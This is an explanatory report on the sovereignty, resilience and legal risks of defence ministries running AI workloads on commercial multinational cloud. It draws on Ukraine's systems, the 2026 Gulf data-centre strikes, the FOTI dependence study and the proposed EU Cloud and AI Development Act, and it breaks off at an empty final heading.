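# Sovereignty and Control When Defence AI Runs on Commercial Multinational Cloud

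## How defence AI comes to run on commercial cloud

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A provider builds and runs data centres, and its customers pay for the processing, storage and software they use instead of buying equipment. The largest providers, which operate worldwide, are called hyperscalers. Three American hyperscalers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, hold most of the market.

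Armed forces and intelligence services are among the customers of commercial cloud companies. *European Cloud Adoption for National Security* (Jarnecki, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes how British intelligence agencies store and process data with AWS, and how Ukrainian ministries moved to Microsoft's cloud and others after Russia's 2022 invasion. A ministry that rents its computing gives up some control over it, and if the provider is foreign, some of that control moves abroad. Officials and companies discuss this as a problem of sovereignty. The United States has a domestic version of the problem, because the private companies that supply its armed forces can disagree with the government about what their products may do.

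Cloud computing relies on virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. *Cloud Computing and International Security*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (Mantellassi and Persi Paoli, 2024), explains that this lets a provider serve many customers from the same hardware, keep their data apart, and adjust each customer's computing capacity as demand changes. Providers sell virtual machines by region, a group of data centres in one area that counts as a single location, such as Frankfurt or London. Customers almost never touch the hardware. They send instructions to the control plane, the software that creates, moves, updates, authorises and stops workloads, which are programs together with the data and computing they need. The orchestration software, which is part of the control plane, chooses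 the machine each workload runs on and therefore its location.

### One workload from training to use

A hypothetical European defence ministry wants a model that finds vehicles in drone video. The ministry owns the drones and their recordings, and it uploads the video to a commercial provider's cloud region inside its own country, where the provider owns the disks. The provider encrypts the files. In the simplest arrangement, the provider's key service also holds the encryption keys, so the provider has the technical means to read the video. The ministry can instead keep the keys on its own equipment, so that the provider stores only data it cannot read.

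The next step is training, which produces a model from data. The ministry starts with a vision model that anyone may download, rents a few dozen accelerators (specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units or GPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI) for two weeks, and adjusts the model on footage in which analysts have marked the vehicles. The provider owns the machines and the control plane. Ordinary training software cannot learn from encrypted video, so the rented machines have to decrypt it first, and the ministry's keys protect the footage less during training than they did in storage. Confidential computing, which means processing inside a protected part of a chip, is designed to reduce this exposure. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The file belongs to the ministry, but anyone who has a copy can run the model without its maker's involvement.

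Inference means using the finished model to answer a request, in this case detecting whether a frame of video contains a vehicle. The ministry copies the weights to laptops in a brigade's command post. It owns the laptops, the model and the keys, and runs its own control software, so no provider can switch the laptops off. But the laptops can't process video from hundreds of drones, so the ministry also runs the model in the region, on the provider's machines and under the provider's control plane.

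Later the ministry adds a tool that lets an analyst ask in ordinary language where vehicles moved overnight. The tool uses a language model owned by an AI company, which sells access to the model but does not hand over its weights. The model runs on a hyperscaler's machines and has to receive the ministry's detections in readable form. At this step the ministry owns only its data. Then the enemy changes its camouflage, the detector starts to miss vehicles, and it has to go back to the training cluster to be retrained.

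Jarnecki describes Avengers, a real Ukrainian system much like the detector. Volunteer engineers built the first version, and a defence ministry innovation centre then developed it. Avengers detects enemy equipment in frames from drones and stationary cameras and passes the results to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management platform. The engineers reportedly used public cloud to build prototypes and train models quickly without hardware of their own. As Avengers grew, they moved to a mixture of public cloud and other infrastructure. The system now helps operators detect thousands of targets a week, and feedback from the front goes into new versions of the models.

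### What the ministry rents, and what it has to look after

The rented accelerators are infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents bare machines and installs the operating system and everything above it. If the ministry had given its footage and training code to a ready-made training service, it would have bought platform as a service, in which the customer builds applications but does not control the underlying infrastructure. The analyst's question-answering tool is software as a service, a finished application that the customer uses over the network.

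Cloud providers describe how they divide security work with customers in a "shared responsibility model". The details vary by company, but the provider typically secures the buildings, hardware and cloud infrastructure, while the customer secures its application data and its credentials, the passwords and permissions that let people in. If an officer at the ministry leaves the drone archive open to anyone with a link, the ministry is at fault. The provider does more of this work as the customer moves from renting bare machines to using finished applications.

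The model divides security tasks but doesn't show who has control, because the party that maintains the hardware can also turn it off. It also doesn't always cover everyone involved, since the seller of a finished application often rents the cloud it runs on from another company. One British official told Jarnecki, "You won't get to choose the infrastructure".

A defence customer can buy these services in several forms. An ordinary public region is the cheapest option and the quickest to start using, and the customer shares its hardware with others, such as supermarkets and banks. In a dedicated region, the provider runs similar equipment for one customer or for a closed group, such as the agencies of one government. A sovereign cloud is sold as meeting a state's demands on location, staff, ownership or control, though Jarnecki notes that neither the EU nor NATO has a unified definition of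 the term. An air-gapped cloud runs a provider's software on machines that are not connected to the provider's network. The customer can also run its own data centre, which requires its own staff and a large initial outlay.

Products sold as "sovereign" differ a good deal. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey, found that hyperscalers run some of them directly, with extra controls over where data goes and who holds the encryption keys. For others, a local company runs the hyperscaler's technology. The French defence group Thales, for example, holds a majority stake in S3NS, which builds on Google's cloud. The survey puts disconnected and air-gapped clouds in a separate tier and finds that buyers use them mostly for national security, defence and critical infrastructure.

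### What AI adds to an older dependence

Governments depended on outside suppliers for software and data storage long before they bought AI. AI adds a new dependence that starts with chips. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the American company Nvidia dominates the design of high-performance AI chips, and US export controls on them delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. The chips are also installed in relatively few places. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 225 cloud regions worldwide, 132 of them with AI accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training.

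Training is also hard to move. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), training a large model takes thousands of accelerators working in step, and a site can draw tens or hundreds of megawatts. The paper rates the portability of training as low and that of inference as medium, since an operator can copy a finished model to many sites but must keep it near its users. These ratings are relative judgements, not measurements. A ministry could train a model as small as a vehicle detector on a modest cluster of its own, but not the language model that answers the analyst's questions.

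That model brings a different kind of dependence, because customers cannot buy a copy of it. Businesses reach proprietary models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini through an application programming interface, a remote access point that takes in a request and returns an answer. The International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) treats access to these interfaces as seriously as access to chips, arguing that both determine what Europeans can do with AI. OpenAI's programme for governments offers local hosting and adaptation to local languages, but Meinhardt and colleagues point out that customers cannot retrain the models independently and that the company does not promise them ownership.

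Models also change often. A ministry that holds its own weights decides when to replace them, and it needs computing power each time it retrains. The seller of a remote model makes that decision for the ministry, and can alter or retire a version the ministry has already tested. Central updating lets a provider repair every customer's system at once, but Jarnecki adds that the same channel can deliver a faulty update to all of them, making it a single point of failure.

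### Who sells, and why ministries buy

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Together they had 61% of a market that had grown 55% in a year to $168 billion for the quarter. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their joint share at 63% a year earlier, but the slight fall has hardly spread the market across more countries. SpaceX and Anthropic, which entered the top ten for the first time, are also American, and Alibaba, with 4%, is the only non-American company in the top five.

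The European cloud market is more concentrated than the world market. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) put the same three companies' share of the European market at 70%. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, so their share fell from 29% to about 15%. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each. According to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*, Synergy's totals cover rented machines, platforms and hosted private clouds. They include all kinds of customers, and defence ministries may well buy in different proportions.

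Ministries have practical reasons to buy from these companies. Some of the work is routine. Fiott and Calcara (2025) write in *Counting on the Cloud?* that the Pentagon used commercial cloud services largely for logistics, data management and payroll. For such work, a unit that needs another server can get one quickly, without going through a procurement process. The systems that the cloud replaces can also be in poor condition. A former British official told Jarnecki that the country once had more than 300 national data centres, none with a register of its software patches, and some close to disrepair. Renting moves the cost of new hardware to the provider, which has commercial reasons to keep the machines current.

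Commercial cloud attracts defence AI buyers because it gives them access to chips and models that a smaller country could hardly afford to develop alone. Buyers also like to get everything in one package. Two officials gave this as the reason their government chose a single hyperscaler for several functions involving highly classified data.

Companies that sell cloud services have helped fund much of the writing on these benefits. AWS supported Jarnecki's study, Microsoft supported Fiott and Calcara's, and Microsoft is among the funders of the UN institute's technology programme. Even so, some people in the defence industry told Jarnecki that moving to the cloud can distract from simpler improvements, and Jarnecki concludes that cloud adoption is associated with better-connected military systems but does not necessarily cause them.

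### Four questions inside "sovereignty"

Whether a ministry's drone workload is sovereign depends on where the machine is, whose law binds the operator, who can administer the system, and who can stop it. The same workload can be sovereign in some of these respects but not others.

Location is the easiest of these to write into a rule. Data residency is a legal or contractual requirement to store or process data in a named territory. It governs only location, which determines whose police can enter the building and whose missiles can reach it. A state can still control data it keeps abroad. Estonia, for example, keeps backups of its critical databases in Luxembourg under an agreement between the two states, in a facility that Jarnecki considers closer to a government's own data centre than to a cloud.

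The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to answer government demands for data wherever the servers are. Lawyers use the term "jurisdictional exposure" for the degree to which a foreign state's law can bind the company that runs a service. For example, a data centre in Frankfurt can meet a German data residency rule while its American operator remains subject to US government orders.

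Administrators are the people who hold working privileges in the control plane. They can change permissions, copy a disk or install an update, whichever country the data centre is in. Encryption keys held by the customer limit what administrators can read in storage.

They do not prevent a cut-off, in which a provider stops or degrades a service by its own choice or on a government's order. A company that cannot view the ministry's video can still close its account. A cut-off can also be slow. If a supplier withholds security patches, the system keeps running but becomes less safe every month. Similarly, nobody can stop the laptops in the command post from outside, but their model becomes outdated without retraining.

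The table gives the usual starting answers for each form of cloud. Contracts and technical controls can shift them.

| Form | Where the machine is | Whose law binds the operator | Who can administer it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public region | The region the customer picks | The host state's and the provider's home state's | The provider's staff, possibly in several countries | The provider, or a government with power over it |
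| Dedicated region | A site agreed with the customer | The same | The provider's staff, often with security clearance | The same |
| Sovereign cloud, run by the hyperscaler | The customer's country or the EU | The same | The provider's staff, often local residents | The same |
| Sovereign cloud, run by a local partner | The customer's country | Chiefly local law | The partner | The partner at once; the hyperscaler by withholding updates |
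| Air-gapped cloud | A secure site, often the customer's own | Depends on who runs it | Local staff with security clearance | Whoever runs the site at once; the provider slowly |
| Own data centre | The customer's site | The customer's own state's | The customer | The customer at once; suppliers slowly |

The EU has tried to score such differences. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* divides sovereignty into eight objectives, including law, data and operations, but also environmental sustainability, which has little to do with foreign control. It grew out of a tender for the EU's own institutions, not for armed forces. A service receives a level from 0 to 4 on each objective, and the lowest becomes its overall level, so a provider cannot make up for weak legal protection with a well-placed data centre. At level 2, the minimum in that tender, a service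 has to keep running if the provider loses access to the foreign technology beneath it, but it may lose its updates and security patches. Level 4 requires complete EU control and no critical dependence on outsiders. The Commission concedes that this level is not relevant today, because Europe depends on others for its chips and hardware.

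## The case that commercial cloud makes armed forces more resilient

Cloud companies and some officials and researchers think European governments worry too much about who owns the cloud and too little about the condition of their own computers. They see a missile strike on a government data centre, an unpatched server or a wartime shortage of computing power as a more immediate danger than an order from Washington. They think a state protects its data and software better by spreading them over many sites, including some abroad, than by keeping everything at home.

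Jarnecki makes this case in the study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), which covered Britain, Ukraine, Estonia and Finland. It drew on 51 interviews and a roundtable at which 12 experts checked the findings. AWS funded the research, but Jarnecki says it was independent. Jarnecki chose the four countries because they are among Europe's keenest adopters of cloud. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, and the study does not compare cloud exhaustively with other technologies. It is therefore better evidence of what cloud did for governments that wanted it than of how a well-run government data centre would have performed.

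Much of the argument concerns the weaknesses of old systems. The ransomware attacks on Costa Rica in 2022 and Indonesia in 2024 mainly struck old systems or private government clouds, and a World Bank report that Jarnecki cites linked the slow recovery to the old technology. A senior cloud architect told Jarnecki that cloud systems make it easier to keep full backups, rebuild quickly and switch to a standby copy, although the architect worked for a hyperscaler. Some interviewees also thought that public cloud has less downtime, but Jarnecki's evidence did not settle whether cloud or self-hosted systems fail more often.

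### What Ukraine and Estonia moved

Since 2022, Russian forces have seized Ukrainian data centres and attacked others with weapons and through computer networks. Ukrainian ministries and companies expected this and moved data and services to clouds inside and outside the country. A 2022 law allowed the government to keep its data abroad, but the permission lapses six months after martial law ends.

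Diia, an app that gives citizens identity documents and access to more than 130 government services, was one of the services that kept running. Jarnecki reports that by December 2023, after 22 months of full-scale war, it had 19.8 million users, 27% more than before. The minister for digital transformation at the time credited the migration with keeping government services going.

Similarly, Ukraine put Delta, the platform that receives detections from Avengers, on public cloud servers immediately after the invasion. Delta combines reports from military sensors and civilians into a live map. It also carries messages between units, streams video from the field and tracks targets. Jarnecki argues that Russia could hit Delta more easily in private data centres than on a public cloud, where the workload moves around, and that a war on this scale takes more computing than national data centres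 can supply. Ukraine has proposed hosting Delta abroad. Jarnecki thinks it probably does so already, but no public source confirms this.

A distant data centre is useful only while the connection works. Delta's users rely on Starlink satellite links, and Ukraine keeps some of the computing in private clouds nearer the front. A country that moves its systems abroad also depends on its international cables, which an enemy can cut. But the enemy can capture equipment kept near the front. Ukrainian engineers have extracted AI models from captured Russian drones and servers and used what they learned to develop countermeasures.

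Ukraine's experience is good evidence that a state under bombardment can run its registers and command systems on commercial cloud. But the United States was supporting Ukraine when it migrated in 2022, so the customer, the providers and the providers' government all wanted the migration to work. Ukraine's experience doesn't show what happens when they disagree.

Estonia planned for occupation by setting up a backup site for state data in Luxembourg, known as a "data embassy", whose founding agreement Jarnecki dates to 2016. In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks, which many believe Russia coordinated, had disrupted Estonia's public and financial services for months. Estonian officials told Jarnecki that the attacks and the experience of restoring property rights after Soviet rule made them reconsider keeping all the state's data at home.

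If an enemy occupied Estonia, a government in exile would keep governing by using the copies in the data embassy, along with digital identity cards and online voting. Someone involved in creating the embassy estimated that this could work for around five years. However, the site runs no live services and does not take over automatically if the data centres in Estonia fail. It protects the state's records, but an army could not switch its command systems to it during a battle. Estonia changed its rules in 2024 and now wants to use more public cloud abroad, which would require further legal changes.

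### Which fears Jarnecki discounts

European critics of American providers often cite the CLOUD Act, one of the US laws that reach data stored abroad. Jarnecki calls the threat exaggerated, arguing that the law serves criminal investigations and requires a warrant for specific data. Citing a briefing by BSA, a software trade association, Jarnecki adds that the law does not permit mass surveillance and that a provider can challenge a warrant that conflicts with another country's law. Jarnecki takes US foreign intelligence law more seriously, but argues that the threshold for using it is high and that strong encryption gives customers some protection.

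Jarnecki also thinks people overstate technical lock-in, where a customer has built so much on one provider's proprietary tools that it can't easily leave. Lock-in can also come from contracts, fees, habit, or staff who know only one company's products. Jarnecki accepts that all of these cause friction, and competition authorities in Britain and France have found both commercial and technical barriers to switching. But none necessarily prevents a move, and many result from the customer's own choices. Ukraine designed Delta with few or no proprietary components, and its engineers are confident they could move it to any infrastructure provider at short notice.

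That confidence comes from closed discussions, not from a published test. A customer that follows this design by avoiding proprietary tools also gives up some of the most advanced ones. The loss can be large for AI, since proprietary language models are among the tools that a customer cannot take with it when it leaves.

Jarnecki treats dependence as a real danger and defines it as using a service that has few or no alternatives or would cost too much to replace. All the providers denied that they would ever switch off a government's national security services. Jarnecki replies that a provider's home government can order it to limit access, and agrees with interviewees who considered US sanctions a valid risk. Many Europeans also distrusted American assurances about confidentiality, citing the surveillance of Angela Merkel's phone.

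For systems that can tolerate almost no interruption, the interviewees agreed that governments should use several clouds and keep an on-premises fallback, so even this side of the debate does not recommend handing everything to one hyperscaler. This setup costs more and is harder to run because each additional connection between systems needs its own access controls.

### A crisis exercise in London

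*Cloud Interoperability Between Allies During Crisis* describes a four-hour exercise in which RUSI tried out some of these choices in September 2025. Microsoft paid for the exercise. The 13 participants came from government and industry, including several American hyperscalers. They formed three groups, each representing an alliance of four countries. In each alliance, one country ran everything on its own premises and the others used different mixtures of hosting. The groups had to connect their countries' systems before an expected invasion by a large neighbour, "Moskva". The hyperscalers belonged to another state, "the Federation".

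At first, most participants saw the country with its own servers as the main obstacle and excluded it from decisions on common standards. After the organisers announced a series of large hyperscaler outages, the groups that had excluded the country brought it back in and used its servers as a fallback for the alliance's data. One group placed its first data embassies there.

A year later in the scenario, Moskva invaded. The Federation stayed neutral and kept the services running, but the organisers warned that the Federation might block particular uses, such as targeting for long-range strikes. One group began negotiating with the hyperscalers during the invasion, and its members later wished they had negotiated with both the companies and the Federation beforehand. All the groups gave up national preferences as the danger grew. Several participants called debates about sovereignty and classification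 peacetime luxuries.

The warning about blocked uses was realistic, since Microsoft ended some services to the Israeli military in the month of the exercise. Jarnecki, who finished gathering data in April 2025, had found no case of a provider suspending a national security service on its own initiative.

RUSI acknowledges that agreement among a handful of engineers and architects around a table cannot show how a real alliance would behave. In the exercise, all four countries faced the same invasion at the same time, which is unlikely within NATO, and the organisers had no agreed way to measure success. Participants often treated sovereignty and survival as opposed, but RUSI thinks this will probably happen only when a threat seems both imminent and existential. The exercise also covered office and administrative systems more than combat systems. Its most useful result is the changed view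 of the country with its own servers, because an alliance whose members all rent from the same few companies would have had no such fallback.

### The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, apparently by landing nearby. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

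Hyperscalers divide each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres, so that if a fire or power cut stops one zone, the others should carry on. The drones put two of the three zones in the UAE region offline. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the standard backup arrangements failed because several sites suffered physical damage at once. AWS confirmed fire, structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fire suppression. According to Tech Policy Press, the businesses reporting outages included three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing platform Careem.

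Drones hit AWS in Bahrain again a few weeks later, and the last reported attack came in early April, according to Tom's Hardware. At the end of that month, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted and Amazon expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). AWS said the damage in Bahrain had affected several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand.

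Customers with usable copies did much better. In a notice reproduced on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, AWS said that most customers in the UAE region had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. This is AWS's own account, and it gives no numbers. The software company Kong had restored part of its Middle East service by the evening of 2 March. According to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), its engineers were moving the service to another region, and the AWS services they needed for this were only starting to work again that day.

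The database company MongoDB told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they could not change their workloads in Bahrain, transfer them to another region or restore them from backup. It had no way to recover data that existed only in Bahrain. A customer cannot get its data out of a region once the machines and control plane there are down, so it has to place a copy elsewhere before an attack. That copy also has to be far enough away, since a customer with one copy in the lost UAE zone and another in Bahrain could have lost both. An AI system also needs free accelerators in the second region, because a saved model is of little use without chips to run it.

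Residency rules did hinder some customers. The UAE and other Gulf states usually require banks to keep customer data in the country. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UAE's central bank issued short-term permits after the strikes that let banks move some data abroad, and it found no similar relaxation elsewhere in the Gulf as of 10 March. Unlock Blockchain reports that the central bank reviews requests individually and treats foreign hosting as an exception. A bank that had followed the ordinary rule would have had no copy abroad when the drones struck, and would have needed both a permit and readable data to make one. These are banking rules, and no public evidence shows what any Gulf armed force kept in the damaged buildings.

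In RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Jarnecki and a RUSI colleague, Noah Sylvia, see the attack as a challenge to the idea that a state becomes sovereign by keeping its data on its own territory, since AWS could offer customers data centres outside the war zone and a purely national provider could not. But they also note that after the strikes the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft and other American technology companies. A state that moves its systems to one of these companies to escape attack may therefore be moving them to a site the enemy already wants to hit.

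Jarnecki and Sylvia think Iran very probably struck the UAE sites on purpose but probably didn't know whether any military used them. It could still have wanted to frighten off investors, disrupt daily life and warn everyone who supports American military power. If so, an attacker doesn't need to find a particular military workload, which weakens the argument that Delta is safer because it can move around a public cloud. The data centres stay where they are even when movement hides the workload. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the UN disarmament institute, points out that data centres can be as large as small cities, which makes them hard to hide and very expensive to defend.

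Ukraine and the Gulf together support the claim that a state gains protection by keeping working copies in places the war doesn't reach, but not the broader claim that cloud is safer. A hyperscaler makes it easier to keep such copies because it already has data centres in many countries. Renting from a hyperscaler inside one threatened country gives much less protection. The Gulf strikes also don't show that government data centres would have survived any better, since nobody has published a comparison.

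### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an object counts as one only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs AI for an army's operations would normally meet both conditions, while one that only stores personnel records for park rangers would not.

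Iranian state media argued that the AWS sites were legitimate targets because the US military uses AI systems hosted on AWS, such as Anthropic's Claude. But a particular building is a legitimate target only if it serves the military or is intended to, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Iranian state television also claimed that the attack was meant to find out what role the centres played, but an attacker has to establish that before striking.

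Just Security found no public information that any armed force used the data centres. The Pentagon generally requires cloud contractors to store its data in the United States or on its own premises, so storing it in these centres would have needed special authorisation. Running AI there is more plausible, because armed forces want computing close to their operations to reduce delay. If no armed force was using the centres or about to use them, the strikes were unlawful.

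If a data centre holds both a targeting system and a hospital's records, however, most lawyers would regard the whole building as a military objective, but they disagree about how to weigh harm to the civilian parts. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not weigh that harm separately when it cannot hit one part of an object without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it must, and that the attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. In the Committee's view, the attacker would also have to consider a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone.

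Backups at other sites are central to the case for cloud, and they reduce what an enemy gains by destroying any one site. Just Security concludes that the site can still be a military objective, but that the smaller gain makes it harder to justify the same civilian harm. Lawyers have not settled whether data is an "object" that the law protects, or whether the loss of a digital service counts as harm when nobody is hurt. They agree that mere inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance, does not count.

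SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, and it wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets. Parties to a conflict must already do what is feasible to protect civilians under their control from attack. An army could meet this duty by using separate data centres, as South Korea does for sensitive defence documents, or by keeping its workloads away from servers that support hospitals and banks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a legal expert, told The Intercept (2026) that mixing military and civilian work could raise legal concerns if it makes a strike more likely or increases the harm to civilians. A dedicated site reduces that risk, but it gives up some of the shared capacity that made commercial cloud attractive and is a clearer target for the enemy.

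The host state's position is even less certain. Jarnecki asks what happens if country A uses a system in a data centre in country B to attack country C. Does B bear any responsibility, may C strike the data centre, and has B entered the war without meaning to? Estonia considered these questions when it planned its data embassy, and Jarnecki leaves them to experts in international law. UNIDIR warns that an army trying to cut off its enemy's computing might feel compelled to strike neutral countries far from the fighting, which could widen the war.

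A host country can also be drawn into a conflict regardless of what its data centres hold. According to Just Security, Iran's bombardment of the UAE and Bahrain was enough to start an armed conflict with each of them. The host then has a duty to protect its civilians, but UNIDIR considers it unclear whether this requires physically separate data centres, and how the host, the state using the data centre and the provider should divide the work. Luxembourg at least agreed to store Estonia's records and knows where they are. A country with an ordinary commercial cloud region might not know that it was hosting part of another state's war effort, because providers do not publish lists of their customers and usually do not know exactly what those customers run.

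## The case that a foreign-owned cloud leaves control abroad

A copy of a ministry's data in a distant country can survive a missile strike at home, but the company that holds it still has to obey its own government's orders. The European Commission and several European think tanks consider this a serious danger of renting from American hyperscalers, and argue that a provider's promises to its customers do not override those orders. Those who take the argument furthest conclude that only a change of owner and supplier removes the risk.

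### The argument from ownership

Suppose the ministry with the drone video rents machines in an American company's cloud region inside its own country. In the contract, the company promises to provide continuous service and keep the data there. If the US government imposes sanctions on the ministry or demands its data, the company has to break either the contract or American law. The ministry could sue, but the company could face penalties at home for disobeying, so people who hold this view expect it to obey the US government. Using a European subsidiary doesn't solve the problem if the American parent still controls it.

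According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed EU law, a foreign state could use such power to spy, to sabotage a system or control it remotely, or to put pressure on Europe through embargoes and sanctions. The Commission adds that the special European versions of cloud services now on sale "do not address the core sovereignty issues". The Brussels Times' *US tech 'kill switch' risks undermining majority of EU defence systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft legal executive declined in 2025 to guarantee to the French Senate that EU data would be safe from the US government.

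The likelihood of such an order depends on politics. *Get over your X*, a plan from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argues that Donald Trump rarely hesitates to use technological dependence as a weapon and that this would probably not change under a different president. Washington could also benefit from the power without using it, because a government that fears losing its command systems may give way in an unrelated dispute.

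The argument is stronger for service cut-offs than for compelled disclosure, because encryption keys held by the customer protect stored data but can't keep a rented machine running. Even Jarnecki, who thinks Europeans exaggerate the threat from the CLOUD Act, accepts that US sanctions are a valid risk.

### How many European armed forces depend on American providers

In April 2026 the Future of Technology Institute (FOTI), a think tank in Brussels, published a study of the 27 EU members and Britain. Desmarais reports in *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns* that the researchers examined procurement notices for government contracts worth more than €143,000 and searched national defence websites for the word "cloud" and the names of Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, they also used national media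 reports.

FOTI found that 23 of the 28 countries appeared to rely on American cloud technology for defence or security. Microsoft was the most common supplier, with customers in 19 countries. FOTI rated 16 countries as high risk: Britain, Ireland, Germany, Poland, Portugal, Denmark, Finland, the three Baltic states, Hungary, Romania, Croatia, Slovenia, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. *Europe's armed forces are too reliant on US cloud providers, report finds* (Sawers, 2026) explains that a country is at high risk if its defence systems depend directly on American companies, or on technology that may not work independently if someone restricts access to it.

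Seven countries were at medium risk: Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. Their immediate suppliers are European companies that use American providers' technology. The researchers found too little information to grade Bulgaria, Cyprus, Malta and Sweden. They considered only Austria largely independent.

The grades describe how directly a ministry buys from an American company, but they are only a rough guide to what would happen in a cut-off. If a European contractor resells a service that runs on an American company's machines, the American company can stop it as quickly as if the ministry had bought it directly. A contractor that runs American software on its own machines has more time. FOTI researcher Tobias Bacherle cited a Swedish estimate that customers could use American cloud software for up to 30 days after sanctions, until the licences expired.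 The estimate is untested, but it suggests that an expired licence could stop a locally run service well before missing security patches made it unsafe.

FOTI also uses "kill switch" broadly. In Desmarais's account, the term covers both US demands for stored data and sanctions that stop a service, although a ministry would need different defences against each. Cori Crider, FOTI's executive director, argues the danger is already real, citing the blocking of the International Criminal Court prosecutor's Microsoft account and Maxar's restrictions on Ukraine's access to satellite images.

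The study cannot show which systems would stop. Procurement notices give the supplier and value of a contract, but rarely which military operations rely on it. A ministry that buys only e-mail and payroll software from Microsoft could receive the same grade as one that runs its targeting on Microsoft's cloud. FOTI calls its count conservative because many contracts are classified and American technology is hard to trace through subcontractors. But secrecy can also hide fallback systems that would make a ministry less vulnerable than it looks. Since 23 countries are already on the list, the missing contracts add more uncertainty about how serious the dependence is than about how common it is.

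The high-risk group includes Britain, Estonia and Finland, three of the four countries in Jarnecki's study. FOTI counts much of what Jarnecki considers resilience as exposure. Both can be right, because a service can protect a state from Russia and still depend on US goodwill.

### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would require

The Commission presented its proposal on 3 June 2026. The Act would make public bodies buy cloud services that meet one of four "Union assurance levels". These differ from the levels in the Commission's earlier framework for its own tender. All four would require the provider to be established in the EU and to keep its infrastructure and customers' data there, although a customer could ask for some exceptions. The table gives the other main requirements from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

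| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Staff | Foreign software | Who assesses the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Allowed | The provider itself |
| 2 | Allowed if the provider shows that it has blocked foreign access, disruption and sanctions | In the EU; EU citizens if the customer asks | Allowed, with remote interference blocked, code audits and a plan for replacing it | An independent auditor |
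| 3 | Barred, except from countries the Commission approves | EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate | As at level 2 | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Barred | As at level 3 | Barred if foreigners control its development and maintenance | An independent auditor |

These rules allow a state to spread its data across the EU. For example, a copy of Estonian data in Luxembourg would comply, while a copy in Canada would generally need an exception. The Act hinders wartime backups less than a rule that kept all data in one country would.

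Level 2 is more lenient than the argument from ownership. An American-owned provider can reach it by demonstrating, among other things, that its parent's control won't oblige it to apply foreign sanctions that EU and national law do not recognise. If American companies must obey their government, legal promises alone seem unlikely to demonstrate this. The provider would have to separate its European service so thoroughly that the parent could not carry out an order to apply the sanctions. In their critique *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future expect level 2 to leave room for "sovereign" services that involve American hyperscalers.

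Level 3 excludes foreign control but allows the Commission to make exceptions for approved countries. An approved country must have an EU decision that its data protection is adequate, and it must open its own market and public contracts to European cloud companies. It must also have no measures that can force a provider to disrupt a service or that hold back advanced technology. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, thinks the approved countries will probably include Britain, Switzerland and the United States. But on a strict reading of the conditions, US sanctions and export controls would seem to rule the United States out. If the Commission approved it anyway, a ministry could buy from an American-owned provider at level 3, and only level 4 would still guarantee a provider free of foreign control.

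From level 2 upwards, the Act stops foreign-operated AI systems from training on data generated by use of the service, but Irion and Warso also found that it does not explicitly extend the ban to all customer data. The ministry uploads its drone footage, so the ban may not cover it, and it would be safer to forbid such training in the contract as well. Irion and Warso recommend requiring providers to get a customer's explicit permission before training any AI system on that customer's data.

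### Defence under the Act, and the state of the bill

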